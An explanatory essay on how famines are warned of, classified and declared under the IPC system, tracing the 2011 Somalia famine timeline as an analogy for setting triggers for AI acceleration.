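# Declaring slow-onset crises: famine classification, the 2011 Somalia famine and triggers for AI acceleration

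## Slow-onset crises, and the difference between a warning, a classification and a trigger

On 20 July 2011 the United Nations declared famine in two regions of southern Somalia, southern Bakool and Lower Shabelle. It was the first famine the UN had declared anywhere in the country since 1991–92, according to UN News' *UN declares famine in two regions of southern Somalia*. Analysts had been publishing warnings for eleven months, since August 2010. By the day of the declaration, tens of thousands of Somalis, most of them children, had died of causes related to malnutrition, according to the United Nations' *The UN declares famine in Somalia* (2011). Mark Bowden, the UN's humanitarian coordinator for Somalia, said in the same announcement that agencies still lacked the resources for food, clean water, shelter and health care.

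Nobody could have named the day the 2011 Somalia famine began. The rains failed, and then the crops. Prices rose, herds died, and at some point a bad year became a famine. What should start a response when a crisis has no single starting event?

People who follow AI face a similar problem. AI acceleration means a rise in the rate of AI progress, especially one that comes from AI systems doing AI research. It may appear as somewhat faster gains on several measures at once, such as test scores or the share of research work that AI systems do, with no single result that obliges a company, regulator or government to discuss a response, let alone act. Somalia is a useful case because the response came late even though the people involved had regular measurements, published thresholds and most of a year's notice. The comparison may be limited, because famine analysts at least agree on what the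 harm looks like.

### What makes a crisis slow-onset

An earthquake starts at a clear moment, everyone can agree that it has happened, and rescuers set out in response. A slow-onset crisis has no such moment and worsens over weeks or months through measurable changes. In a policy brief published three months before the Somali declaration, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, OCHA (2011), wrote that a slow-onset emergency does not emerge from "a single, distinct event" but builds up gradually, often as several events combine. Drought is its standard example.

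The line between slow-onset and rapid-onset crises is not sharp. OCHA gives the example of floods, which agencies class as rapid-onset disasters even though water from heavy rain upstream can take a month to reach the people it floods. A slow crisis can also begin where conditions are already bad. In parts of the Sahel, acute malnutrition stays high even in years without a drought, so it is hard to say when a family passes from chronic hardship into an emergency.

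OCHA thought the distinction worth keeping because a crisis that builds slowly leaves time to reduce it. Aid agencies can help herders sell animals while the animals still fetch a price, or hand out seed for quick-growing crops. According to OCHA, however, they usually wait until the acute phase and then respond as they would to a sudden disaster, mainly with large shipments of food. The brief does not represent the UN's official view. It acknowledges that the case for early response needed better evidence. Most analysts believed that acting early was cheaper and kinder, but few evaluations had shown it.

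### Five terms that people confuse

An *indicator* is a measurement that changes as a crisis develops, such as rainfall, the price of grain or the death rate. An *early warning* is a forecast, issued before the worst effects arrive, that a crisis is likely or possible. A *classification* is a technical judgement that conditions in a place match a defined level of severity. A *declaration* is a public statement by an authority that a classified crisis exists. A *trigger* is a condition, fixed in advance, that starts a specified action when met.

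An invented drought shows how each stage can occur without the next. In October the rain gauges in a farming district record half the usual rainfall, but the only analyst who reads them is on leave, so nobody issues a warning. She returns in December and publishes a warning that the harvest will probably fail and many families will run short of food by March. There is still no classification, because nobody has compared conditions in the district with a scale of severity. In April survey teams weigh children, ask families what they have eaten and count recent deaths, and a panel of experts concludes that the district meets the definition of famine. The government, which faces an election in May, disputes the survey. UN officials need its permission to work there and keep quiet, so nobody declares a famine. In June, after the election, the president declares one on television. The declaration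 triggers no automatic response, because no ministry or donor had decided in advance what it would do, and they begin a round of meetings about funding.

The same district could have had only a trigger. Suppose a donor had signed an agreement in September to send cash to every poor household if October's rainfall was below 60 percent of average. The payments would have gone out in November, before any warning, classification or declaration.

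In practice, warning and classification overlap, because analysts can classify future conditions as well as present ones. The *Integrated Food Security Phase Classification Technical Manual Version 1.1* (IPC Global Partners, 2008), the handbook in force during the Somali famine, counted any analysis that projects forward as early warning. By that definition, a statement that an area will probably be in famine by August is both a warning and a classification. A forecast can also fall outside the classification scale. "Risk of Famine" means that famine could occur in a plausible worst case, though it is not the most likely outcome, and IPC (2024) expressly treats it as a statement rather than a classification.

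Classification and declaration are harder to keep apart. Experts classify a famine but do not declare it; governments and international agencies have typically done that, according to IPC's fact sheet and Michigan Public's *A declaration of famine is rare. It's now happened twice in 2025* (2025). Yet FEWS NET's *The Famine Review Process and Famine Review Committee (FRC)* (2024), although written by specialists, uses "declare" for the technical step. The slip matters because declaring a famine is a political decision. The affected government and several international agencies usually make it together, according to the Norwegian Refugee Council's *What is a famine?*. Sources told Devex, for *Are slow famine declarations costing lives?*, that the UN could technically declare a famine without the government's backing, but that politicians have a lot of influence in practice. A government may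 deny a famine to hide its own weakness or to punish a separatist region, or it may exaggerate hunger to attract donors.

A threshold becomes a trigger when somebody attaches an action to it. OCHA wanted agencies to agree on triggers for each country as part of their ordinary planning, so that crossing one would start work automatically. It hoped that precise triggers would keep political influence, real or suspected, out of the decision. Crossing a trigger would start only contingency planning for the specific crisis and would not guarantee money or food.

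### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator changes before the harm occurs, while a lagging indicator changes with the harm or after it. Rural southern Somalia depends on two rainy seasons, from April to June and from October to December, for pasture, crops and much of its paid farm work. When one fails, families harvest less grain, their animals give less milk, and labourers lose wages just as food becomes more expensive. Townspeople are affected too, since they buy their food from the countryside. Children then lose weight, and deaths rise. Rainfall and prices are therefore leading indicators, and the death rate is a lagging one.

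Child malnutrition follows a shortage of food but comes before many of the deaths. It is therefore a lagging indicator for an agency trying to prevent hunger, but can still serve as a warning for one trying to prevent deaths. OCHA complained that some agencies had traditionally waited for malnutrition figures to "prove" that a slow-onset emergency existed, although analysts could define earlier signs.

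Earlier signs are also harder to interpret. *2011 famine in South Somalia*, by Nur, Busili and colleagues, records that camel herders and farmers went through the same failed rains in 2010 and 2011, but the herders could move their animals to somewhat better land and suffered less. The same shortfall of rain can therefore affect neighbouring groups differently. For this reason, the IPC Global Partners set no common thresholds for rainfall, harvests or market prices, whose meaning depends on local conditions. Death rates can be compared between places, and the 2008 handbook gives common reference values for deaths and acute malnutrition.

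This doesn't rule out local thresholds for rain or prices, which the IPC Global Partners allowed for. OCHA argued that rainfall and food prices alone, which nearly every country records in some form, would be enough to agree on certain triggers. But anyone who acts on such triggers will sometimes respond to a drought that would have passed without disaster. According to the 2008 handbook, exaggerating a crisis can waste resources and undermine livelihoods, while missing one can cost lives.

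### The IPC: a common scale that began in Somalia

In 2011, analysts used the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a name that covers both a five-phase scale of acute food insecurity and the partnership that runs it. Before the IPC existed, organisations used their own terms for hunger, and a place that one team called an "emergency" could be in better condition than a place that another team described more mildly. This made it difficult to decide where to send scarce aid. Attempts to standardise such terms go back at least to the Indian Famine Codes of the 1880s.

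Analysts at the UN food agency's unit for Somalia began using and developing the IPC in February 2004, and Nicholas Haan, the unit's chief technical adviser, wrote the first manual in 2006. By 2008 eight agencies and charities had adopted the IPC. The 2012 edition turned a local scheme into a global scale, according to the IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021), which lists 15 partner organisations.

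The names of the phases have changed since the Somali famine, which can confuse readers of documents from the time. The table below condenses the descriptions in FEWS NET's *What is the IPC?* and gives the 2008 names in the last column.

| Phase today | What households in it face | Name in 2008 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. None (household) or Minimal (area) | They meet food and other basic needs without unusual or unsustainable measures | Generally Food Secure |
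| 2. Stressed | They eat just enough but cannot afford some other essentials without strain | Moderately/Borderline Food Insecure |
| 3. Crisis | They have gaps in their food, or avoid them only by using up what they live from, such as livestock | Acute Food and Livelihood Crisis |
| 4. Emergency | They have large gaps, with very high malnutrition and excess deaths, or avoid them only by extreme measures | Humanitarian Emergency |
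| 5. Catastrophe (household) or Famine (area) | They have an extreme lack of food after exhausting every way of coping; starvation and destitution are evident | Famine/Humanitarian Catastrophe |

Analysts generally give an area the most severe phase that at least 20 percent of its people have reached or passed. For Famine, the area must also reach thresholds for child malnutrition and deaths, so a family can be in Catastrophe while the area around it is not in Famine. Analysts from several organisations weigh the available evidence, some of which may conflict, and agree on the phase that fits best, so the phase is a judgement rather than a direct measurement.

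Aid was always meant to start before famine. USAID's *Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) Explainer for Acute Food Insecurity* (2023) marks Phases 3, 4 and 5 as needing urgent humanitarian assistance, and the World Food Programme's chief economist, Arif Husain, said in UN News' *What is famine?* that his agency works "very, very hard at the crisis level" so that people do not reach Phase 5. But these are intentions, and the 2008 handbook calls its list of suitable responses for each phase "non-prescriptive", so the phases are not triggers by the definition above.

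### Who produces the analysis, and who holds the money

Two organisations did most of the analysis on Somalia. The Food Security and Nutrition Analysis Unit (FSNAU), part of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, was set up in 1994, after the famine of 1992–93. It surveys nutrition, harvests and livelihoods inside the country, and in July 2011 alone it carried out 18 nutrition surveys in the south. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) is US-funded and covers many countries. It maps current hunger and projects it over about eight months. It uses the IPC's scale but can publish without the agreement of every IPC partner. The UN based its declaration for Somalia on the two organisations' joint analysis.

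Neither of them controlled relief funds. The European Commission and the US aid agency USAID were paying for the Somali unit's work in the years before the famine, but donors still decided whether to pay for relief, and UN agencies and charities had to raise money from them before they could expand their work. The IPC Global Partners built this separation between analysis and funding into their procedure. Analysts first establish how bad the situation is. Others then consider which responses would help, and logistics and finance are considered only at the third stage, response planning. This was meant to shield the analysts from institutional, financial and political pressure, so that nobody could adjust a classification to suit a budget.

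The drawback of this arrangement is that an accurate warning can reach people who have no duty to act on it. Nur and colleagues, who were nutrition analysts at FSNAU, concluded that there had been enough early analysis for a timely response, but that finding the money remained a struggle until the famine declaration brought significant assistance. They were defending their unit's record, but they also list by date the alerts from FSNAU and FEWS NET, more than a dozen in total between August 2010 and June 2011.

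## How a famine is classified: three thresholds and an expert review

Analysts can issue an alert when the rains fail and grain prices climb. To classify an area as being in Famine now, they need evidence of what has already happened to the people who live there. The current manual of the IPC, version 3.1, sets three thresholds, and an area has to reach all of them:

- At least 20 percent of households have an extreme lack of food.
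- At least 30 percent of children under five are acutely malnourished.
- At least 2 people in every 10,000 die each day, or at least 4 in every 10,000 children under five, from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease.

Whether a death counts towards the threshold depends on its cause. An epidemic among well-fed people could push the death rate past 2 without a famine, and analysts would have to exclude those deaths. They also exclude all deaths from trauma, even that of a man killed by a shell while queuing for bread, but they include deaths of unknown cause.

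Despite its milder name, Emergency, the phase below Famine, may have a death rate almost as high. USAID describes an area in Emergency as one where 15 to 30 percent of children are acutely malnourished and between 1 and 2 people per 10,000 die each day.

### Measuring the lack of food

Survey teams usually measure extreme hunger with the Household Hunger Scale. Interviewers ask families how often in the past 30 days there was no food of any kind in the house, how often someone went to sleep hungry, and how often someone went a whole day and night without eating. Each answer scores 0 for "never", 1 for "rarely" or "sometimes", and 2 for "often". A household matches Phase 5 if its total is 5 or 6, which requires answering "often" to at least two questions and at least "rarely" to the third.

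Agencies collect other measures, but most cannot separate Phase 5 from Phase 4. The Food Consumption Score, for instance, records which food groups a household ate over a week and how often, but a "poor" score fits either phase. A fuller method, Household Economy Analysis, compares the food and cash a household can obtain with what it needs to survive, and a shortfall of half or more indicates Phase 5. Building the baseline for this method takes dozens of interviews. In practice, the Hunger Scale is often the only available measure with a Phase 5 cut-off.

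Analysts also have to interpret the scores. In 2016 they classified Tete, Mozambique, as Phase 3, Crisis, although 44 percent of households had a poor Food Consumption Score, which on its own would have pointed to Emergency or worse. They knew that 13 percent of households there scored poorly even after the harvest in a normal year, because people ate mainly cereals and vegetables, and they found that fewer than 10 percent had resorted to emergency measures to get by.

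If a team has reliable figures for malnutrition and deaths but none for food, it can infer the share of households in extreme hunger from at least four other pieces of evidence, but it has to write down how.

### Measuring malnutrition

The standard test for acute malnutrition compares a child's weight with the median for healthy children of the same height. A child more than two standard deviations below that median counts as acutely malnourished, as does a child with oedema, a swelling that severe malnutrition can cause. In a healthy population only about 2 percent of children would be that thin, whereas the famine threshold is acute malnutrition in 30 percent of children.

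Weighing and measuring children takes equipment and time. A quicker test measures the middle of the upper arm with a tape, and a reading below 125 millimetres counts as acute malnutrition. For arm measurements, the IPC sets the famine cut-off at 15 percent of children instead of 30.

In the case of Gaza, critics took this lower figure to mean that the IPC had relaxed its standard. In a reply printed by The Jewish Chronicle, the IPC said it had accepted arm measurements since 2019 and had used them in famine classifications for South Sudan in 2020 and Sudan in 2024. It also said the two tests need different thresholds because they measure different things.

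The IPC is right that the rule predates the dispute, but arm measurements are weaker evidence. According to the manual, agreement between the two tests varies from place to place and is usually only 40 to 50 percent, and no global thresholds for arm circumference existed until researchers developed some for the IPC. Analysts therefore have to consider how the two tests relate locally and look for other evidence of what is making children thin. Where aid workers have access, arm data support only the less certain of the two kinds of Famine classification described below.

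### Surveys and margins of error

Survey teams cannot visit every home, so they pick villages or neighbourhoods, called clusters, at random and then pick households within each one. This saves a great deal of travel but makes the estimates less precise, because neighbours tend to resemble each other. Thirty families in one village provide less information about a district than thirty families scattered across it.

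The IPC treats 25 clusters as a good sample. As weaker evidence it will accept five clusters and 90 observations. The figure of 90 comes from the usual formula for sample size:

n ≥ d × Z² × P(1 − P) / D²

P is the share of households that analysts expect to find in the condition, D is the margin of error they accept, Z sets the confidence level, and d corrects for similarity between neighbouring households. The IPC uses 20 percent for P, 8.5 percentage points for D, 1.65 for Z (90 percent confidence) and 1.5 for d, which gives a sample of about 90 households.

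If a survey of that size finds 20 percent of households in extreme hunger, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 28 percent, so the survey alone cannot show whether the area has crossed the threshold. The IPC therefore wants several pieces of evidence whenever analysts use weaker surveys. Even with good surveys for all three thresholds, a Famine classification needs at least four more pieces of evidence, such as harvest estimates or market prices, with at least two from the current season.

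Sometimes survey teams cannot enter an area, such as a besieged town. Analysts may then use interviews with people who have just fled, brief visits by helicopter, or data from similar places nearby. They can classify Famine if they have such evidence for at least two of the three thresholds.

### Counting deaths in a district of 100,000 people

To estimate a death rate, interviewers ask each household who has died during a recall period, ideally about the past 90 days. A much shorter period would record too few deaths to give a stable rate. A longer one would include calmer months from before the crisis, so analysts who use one have to explain how the figure reflects recent conditions.

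In a district of 100,000 people, the threshold of 2 deaths per 10,000 a day means 20 deaths a day, or 1,800 over a 90-day recall period. If the district's normal death rate is 0.5 to 0.8 per 10,000 a day, 450 to 720 people would have died in that period anyway. A district that only just reaches the threshold has therefore already had 1,080 to 1,350 excess deaths, which is why critics argue that the famine criteria detect a disaster too late.

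Survey teams estimate the death rate from a sample instead of counting all 1,800 deaths. A team might visit 25 clusters and interview 24 households in each. With an average of six people per household, the sample covers 3,600 people. At the threshold rate, the team should hear of about 65 deaths. If it hears of 55, the estimated death rate is 1.7 per 10,000 a day, which is below the threshold, but chance could easily explain the difference. With the same correction for clustering as before, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 2.2.

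If the interval around the overall death rate includes 2, the IPC allows analysts to use the rate for children under five, which is typically about twice the overall rate. Suppose the sample includes 720 young children, and 28 of the 55 people who died were among them. The under-five rate is then 4.3 per 10,000 a day, which meets the threshold of 4. With 25 child deaths, the rate would have been 3.9 and the district would have fallen below the threshold.

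A difference of three deaths in a sample is weak evidence for deciding whether a famine exists. Any fixed threshold will produce borderline cases like this one, but the analysts would also have other evidence to consider.

### Households in Catastrophe, areas in Famine

Because Catastrophe applies to households and Famine to areas, thousands of families can be in Catastrophe in a district that is not in Famine.

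Suppose that 18,000 people in the district of 100,000 live in households in Catastrophe. That is 18 percent of the population, which is too few for the district to be in Famine. Or suppose that 25,000 people are in Catastrophe, but the harvest failed only recently and 24 percent of children are acutely malnourished. The district is still not in Famine, because hunger takes time to show in children's weight and then in deaths. In both cases, the families in Catastrophe face the same danger as they would in a classified famine, so the IPC tells analysts to draw attention to them.

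The result can also depend on where analysts draw the boundary. They may classify any region, town, camp or group of households that has at least 10,000 people. If the 18,000 people in Catastrophe all lived in one camp, the camp could be in Famine while the district around it was not. The IPC Famine Review Committee (2020) examined smaller areas of South Sudan's Pibor county than the national analysts had, and found that famine was likely in four of them.

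### What the different famine statements mean

News reports often conflate several statements that analysts distinguish. The table gives the current terms, following the IPC's famine fact sheet (2024).

| Statement | What analysts have concluded | Is it a classification? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Famine with solid evidence | Clear evidence shows that the area has reached all three thresholds | Yes |
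| Famine with reasonable evidence | Clear evidence shows that it has reached two thresholds, and analysts judge that it has probably reached the remaining one | Yes |
| Projected Famine | The area will most likely reach the thresholds during a stated future period | Yes |
| Risk of Famine | The area could reach them if events go worse than expected, and there is a realistic chance of this | No |

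"Solid" and "reasonable" describe the evidence for a famine, and FEWS NET's *Integrated Phase Classification* treats the two classifications as equally severe. The IPC introduced the label "Famine Likely" in April 2019, according to WFP's *New guidelines to enhance food insecurity and malnutrition analysis* (2019), and renamed it "Famine with reasonable evidence" in 2022, although the 2021 manual still has the old wording. The old label was easy to misread because "likely" sounds like a forecast, but analysts also applied it to famines that they believed were already under way.

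Analysts can project Famine before an area has reached any of the thresholds. They set out what they expect to happen to factors such as rainfall, prices and fighting, and classify the most likely result. They count aid that agencies have planned and will probably be able to fund and deliver, but not aid that agencies have only requested. A projected Famine therefore means that analysts expect a famine despite the planned aid. If donors respond with enough new money, the projection may turn out wrong through no fault of the analysts.

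When analysts report a risk of Famine, they do not give a number of people affected. The term is in regular use. For example, in October 2026 the Food Security Portal carried an IPC alert about a new risk of Famine in Somalia, linked to flooding.

Several of these labels can apply within a few miles of each other. For August 2025, *GRFC 2025 September Update* (2025), an update to an annual report on food crises, lists Famine as confirmed in Gaza governorate and projected in two governorates to its south by the end of September. North Gaza was not classified for lack of data, although conditions there were probably similar or worse.

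People in an area left blank on the map may still be short of food. Jean-Martin Bauer of the World Food Programme told Michigan Public that reliable figures for deaths from causes other than violence are especially hard to collect in a war, and that missing data can delay a classification.

### The famine review, step by step

A national working group of government staff, UN agencies and charities usually does the first analysis and tries to reach agreement. An ordinary round of analysis takes one to three months, not counting planning.

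If the national group concludes that at least one area is in Famine, or will be, its findings must be reviewed before release. A review can also begin if its members cannot agree on a possible Famine. The IPC's central office, the Global Support Unit, can start one if it is worried about an area, and so can any partner organisation. Dawn's *How global hunger monitor determines famine* reports that 19 organisations oversee the IPC, so a government that sits on the national group cannot easily block a review of a suspected famine.

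It can still cause delay. According to CNBC Africa, the IPC announced a new rule on 22 November 2024 for exceptional cases, such as when a government interferes or stalls. Once evidence points to famine in such a case, the IPC's own experts are to take over the government-led analysis within two weeks.

The review starts with a preparation team of specialists who took no part in the original analysis. They check whether the national group followed the rules and list the weak points for the Famine Review Committee.

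The committee consists of four to six independent experts in food security, nutrition and mortality, according to the manual and FEWS NET. *A Brief History of Famine Declaration, and a Perspective on Gaza* (Santana, 2025) puts the maximum at seven and names seven people for the August 2025 review, including the IPC's own global programme manager as chair. Experts count as independent if they had no part in the analysis and have no stake in its result, even if they come from within the field. Nicholas Haan, who wrote the first IPC manual, and Daniel Maxwell of Tufts University appear in all four of the reviews for which Santana lists members. Few people have the experience to judge a famine analysis, so some repetition is probably unavoidable, but the same small group has repeatedly interpreted the thresholds.

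Committee members do not run surveys of their own. They go through the existing evidence on food, malnutrition and deaths and decide whether a Famine classification is plausible. They can reach several conclusions:

- They can confirm the classification, with solid or with reasonable evidence.
- They can reject it, if the evidence indicates that the area has not reached the thresholds.
- They can find that the evidence does not allow an answer. In May 2024 the committee was "unable to make a determination" about northern Gaza, according to the World Peace Foundation (2024).
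- They can decline to classify a Famine and warn of a risk of one instead, as they did for Tigray in Ethiopia in 2021.

They can also use some judgement when the data fall short. In South Sudan in 2017, as Santana recounts, the committee accepted a Famine classification while acknowledging that the evidence did not fully meet the IPC's minimum requirements. The manual now explicitly allows the committee and the national group to consult and classify a famine on the whole body of evidence when strong but incomplete evidence suggests one.

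A review typically takes two to three weeks. At the threshold death rate, 280 to 420 people in the district of 100,000 would die in that time, including those who would have died anyway. The committee then reports to the national working group, the IPC's steering committee and the government. The national group can adjust its analysis in response, and the IPC publishes the committee's report with the national one.

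### The declaration, and what it obliges anyone to do

After the review, governments and UN agencies decide whether and when to declare a famine publicly.

A famine classification does not legally require anyone to act. The standard IPC famine alert includes the phrase "immediate action required", but it does not oblige donors to release money or armies to open roads. The IPC lists this as a limitation of its system.

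As Santana points out, starving civilians can be a war crime, which gives the committee's findings some legal as well as political weight. But the crime does not depend on the classification, so a commander who starves a town of 5,000 people, too small for the IPC to classify, could still face prosecution.

### The rules in force in 2011

Much of this procedure did not exist when famine struck Somalia. FSNAU and FEWS NET made the July 2011 classification under the 2008 handbook, which FAO published. The IPC's *Integrated Food Security Phase Classification Technical Manual Version 2.0* (2012) added self-assessment and peer review. The IPC set up the Famine Review Committee in 2014, at first under the name Emergency Review Committee.

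The thresholds used in 2011 were much the same as today's. According to Santana's summary of the evidence, more than 30 percent of children in southern Bakool and Lower Shabelle were acutely malnourished, more than 2 people per 10,000 were dying each day, and families had severe difficulty getting food.

However, the analysts had fewer ways to express doubt. The "Famine Likely" label would not exist for another eight years, so they had no separate label for a famine they could see but not fully document. The 2008 handbook did give them three grades for the risk that an area would move into a worse phase: watch, moderate risk and high risk.

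They also did not need approval from a standing outside committee before publishing, so a famine review was not what delayed the declaration in Somalia.

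## What was known in Somalia before July 2011, and when the money came

Until March 2011 the analysts who followed Somalia were mostly forecasting drought and hunger. When they did warn of famine, they described it as something that could happen if the next rains went very badly. So it isn't enough to count the warnings. To judge whether anyone ignored a clear forecast of famine, one has to look at what each warning contained. The main dates, most of them from the chronology that Nur and colleagues compiled, were these:

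| Date | What analysts or the UN announced | Kind of statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2010 | La Niña conditions had formed and would probably bring a dry season | Drought forecast |
| 16 December 2010 | The October–December rains were very poor and most southern crops had failed | Report on the drought |
| 28 January 2011 | 2.4 million people needed aid after the crop failure | Seasonal assessment |
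| 15 March 2011 | The next rains would probably be poor; famine was possible in places if they were very poor | Drought forecast with a conditional famine warning |
| 6 May 2011 | The April rains had been poor | Report on the drought |
| 7 June 2011 | The eastern Horn of Africa had the world's most severe food emergency | Emergency alert |
| 20 July 2011 | Famine in southern Bakool and Lower Shabelle | Declaration |
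| 3 August 2011 | Famine in parts of Middle Shabelle and among displaced people in Mogadishu and the nearby Afgoye corridor | Declaration |
| 5 September 2011 | Famine in Bay | Declaration |
| 3 February 2012 | The famine was over | Declared end |

### Forecasts of drought, August 2010 to January 2011

Somalia's April–June rains in 2010 were exceptionally good, and by August food prices had eased and fewer people were short of food. But the surface of the central Pacific was cooling, a pattern called La Niña that tends to bring dry weather to the eastern Horn of Africa from October to December and can also reduce the March–May rains.

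In *La Niña and Food Security in East Africa* (2010), a brief for officials, FEWS NET expected poor pasture, less farm work and a gradual reversal of recent gains. It said the drought would be milder if the Indian Ocean kept warming and could be worse if the ocean cooled. In its key messages, FEWS NET promised a further brief but did not mention famine or request action.

FEWS NET's August brief predicted a drought. *Somalia's Famine-Affected Area Expands*, a US government page on the findings of September 2011, later overstated this by crediting FEWS NET with having predicted the likelihood of famine more than a year earlier.

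Within three months, FEWS NET called for early action. In an alert of 2 November 2010, cited in Global Issues' *East Africa Food Crisis 2011* (2011), it advised that supporting people's livelihoods in advance could reduce the likely effects of La Niña.

The rains then failed, and FSNAU's *Focus on Post Deyr 10/11 Season Early Warning* (2010), published on 16 December, reported failed crops in most of the southern farming regions. Crop failure was now an observation, but higher prices and more hunger in early 2011 were still forecasts. The report listed Bakool among the areas of greatest concern but forecast a milder impact in Bay, which had had several good harvests in a row.

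OCHA's *Drought Concerns & Response Plan* (2011) reports that by 11 January the UN's humanitarian coordinator had released $4.5 million from a pooled fund for Somalia, and aid agencies had put forward 16 farming and livelihood projects for it. OCHA also asked the authorities in the drought areas to let aid workers in, and asked donors to fund the World Food Programme (WFP) early because WFP expected major breaks in its food supply from March. A recent survey in the Juba regions had found 30 percent of children acutely malnourished. That was the famine threshold for malnutrition, but OCHA compared it only with the much lower level at which agencies release emergency aid.

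The full seasonal assessment came out on 28 January. According to FSNAU's *Somalia faces severe water crisis as drought looms* (2011), the number of people who needed aid had risen by 20 percent to 2.4 million, about a third of the population, and local cereal prices had risen by up to 80 percent. The unit's chief technical adviser, Grainne Moloney, asked for support to help farmers cope with erratic weather. But she also said that some households in Lower Shabelle and Bay still had grain from the 2010 harvest, and that the country's crop for the year as a whole was about average.

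Both regions were in famine by September. Moloney may well have been right about the grain stores, but a national average was little help to farm labourers who had no grain of their own and no harvest work. A donor who read the January release carefully would have expected a bad year in the south, but would not have singled out Lower Shabelle as a likely place for famine.

### What the March warning contained

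On 15 March FEWS NET and its partners published *Below-average March to May rains forecast in the Eastern Horn* (2011), the alert that later accounts treat as the famine warning. It covered parts of Somalia, Ethiopia and Kenya. By some measures the last rains had been the worst in thirty years. In the southern Somali town of Baidoa, red sorghum cost 130 percent more than a year earlier.

In the scenario the analysts thought most likely, the coming rains would reach 60 to 80 percent of average and hunger would get worse between April and September. In the worst case, less than half the usual rain would fall, crops would fail and livestock would die on a massive scale. The analysts considered "localized famine conditions" possible only in the worst case, and only in the farming areas of Juba and Hiran, where aid workers had little access and child malnutrition was already above 25 percent in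 December. They did not give a probability for the worst case. In today's IPC terms, their warning would be close to a statement of a risk of Famine.

FEWS NET wrote that large-scale emergency aid was needed for existing hunger, and that conditions would stay critical until at least May or June even if the rains were average. Donors therefore had good reason to pay even if they doubted that famine was coming. FEWS NET also asked agencies to start large-scale contingency planning immediately and to find new ways of reaching people in the closed areas.

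Chris Hillbruner of FEWS NET and Moloney assessed these warnings in 2012, in FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough*. They considered the warnings for Somalia notable for their timeliness, quality and quantity, and for their use of a formal definition of famine, and they pointed to the "specific Famine warning" of March. They concluded that without incentives to act early, preventable crises would probably continue however good the warnings were.

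Valerie Guarnieri, a regional director of the World Food Programme, disagreed. She told the broadcaster VOA that agencies, including her own, had given some warnings, but the sense was that nobody had warned loudly or clearly enough.

Both sides have an interest in the answer, since Hillbruner and Moloney were assessing their own organisations' work and an agency that responded late has reason to find the warnings unclear. But Guarnieri has a point about the March alert. According to its headline, the "current crisis" was "likely to worsen", and its opening paragraph referred to a possible "major crisis". The word "famine" appeared only once, in the paragraph on the worst case on the second page, so an official who read only the first page would not have seen it.

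The alert also named the wrong places. The UN never declared famine in Juba or Hiran, although some people in Juba faced food shortages as severe as those in the famine areas. The error matters less because FEWS NET had asked for aid across southern and central Somalia, but it shows how rough the forecast was even four months ahead.

### When famine became likely

The outlook worsened in April, but anyone who followed only the headline number of people in crisis would have missed it, because that number had not changed since January. In FEWS NET's *Somalia Food Security Outlook April to September 2011* (2011), analysts still assumed that rainfall would most likely be roughly 80 percent of average, but they warned that the worst case, as little as 50 percent, was "becoming increasingly likely". They asked for life-saving aid for the farming areas of the south and several pastoral areas. In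 *Outcome of Jilaal Dry Season* (2011), dated 19 April, FSNAU described a harsh dry season with many livestock deaths but kept its January classification, with 2.4 million people in crisis.

On 6 May FEWS NET issued an alert about the poor April rains. There was still some hope, because the season runs until June. *Aid Groups Warn of Somalia Food Crisis* (Onyiego, 2011) reported that rain had reached much of East Africa by 13 May, but that it might already be too late for Somalia. A coalition of charities was asking for immediate action there.

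In its alert of 7 June, FEWS NET called the situation in the eastern Horn "the most severe food security emergency in the world today", according to the BBC's *East Africa faces 'world's worst food security crisis'*. Poor households in some pastoral areas of Somalia could not get the basic food they needed to survive. FEWS NET described the existing response as inadequate and called for urgent, large-scale emergency aid to save lives and treat malnourished children. Ten days later, FSNAU's *Food Crisis Monitor* (2011) reported that local cereal prices had almost tripled in some sorghum-growing areas since May 2010.

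At the end of June, Mark Bowden, the UN's humanitarian coordinator for Somalia, warned that without action deaths could reach a level that "takes us back almost 20 years" (*U.N. Official Warns of Humanitarian Crisis in Somalia*, Inter Press Service, 2011). Somalia's last famine had been almost 20 years before, so he came close to forecasting another, though he didn't use the word.

A careful reader of this evidence could have known in mid-March that famine was possible. By early May that reader would have had good reason to suspect it was coming, and by about 7 June it was more likely than not. In March, the risk of famine had depended on the rainy season being very poor, and by June the season was nearly over and had been very poor. A second harvest was failing, food prices were still climbing, and aid agencies had little access to the worst areas. At that point, probably only a large and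 rapid relief effort could have prevented a famine, and nobody had funded one.

That was six weeks before the declaration, and it was already late. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Somalia famine worst in past 25 years* reports that deaths peaked between May and August. To act before most of the deaths, an agency would have had to respond to the possibility of famine in March or April.

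This estimate was made with hindsight, and the analysts were more cautious at the time. The last forecast of famine before the declaration came 15 days earlier, on 5 July, when *Famine warning for southern Somalia* (2011), from the humanitarian news service IRIN, reported FEWS NET's warning that localised famine could appear in September. Nicholas Haan, the IPC's global manager, said it would take one or more further setbacks: another jump in prices, worse fighting that blocked aid or trade, a harvest even poorer than predicted, or the failure of the next rains in October. By then, people in Lower Shabelle had already been dying at famine rates for weeks.

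### The July surveys

In interviews from July 2011 that appear in PRI's *What makes famine* (2013), Hillbruner said that food shortages and malnutrition in parts of Somalia had crossed the famine thresholds by May and June, but that he and his colleagues could not yet classify a famine because they had no overall death rate. FSNAU's teams began collecting data on deaths early in July.

The unit had to manage most of the surveys from a distance, because its staff could not move freely in the south. On 14 July the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention received a request to help analyse the results. CDC's *Notes from the Field* (2011) describes surveys in 17 zones, each an area where people make their living in much the same way. By 1 August analysts had checked the data from 15 of them:

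- In 11 zones, more than 30 percent of children were acutely malnourished, with rates from 39 to 55 percent.
- In four zones, more than 2 people in every 10,000 were dying each day.
- Three zones were above both thresholds: the mixed farming and herding areas of Bakool and of Lower Shabelle, and the camps for displaced people at Afgoye.

FEWS NET's *Famine in Somalia*, a fuller account of the evidence, counts 16 surveys, with five areas above the threshold for deaths and 11 above the threshold for malnutrition. Most of the south met the malnutrition threshold but far fewer places met the one for deaths, so the death rate decided where the UN declared famine.

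For food, the analysts relied on Household Economy Analysis. In the farming and herding zone of Bakool, where 40 percent of households were poor, the harvest was 88 percent below that of a normal year. The amount of sorghum a family could buy by selling a goat had fallen by 76 percent. Nur and colleagues estimated that poor households could get only 40 to 50 percent of the food they needed in August and September. This far exceeded the famine threshold, which requires a fifth of households to face an extreme lack of food.

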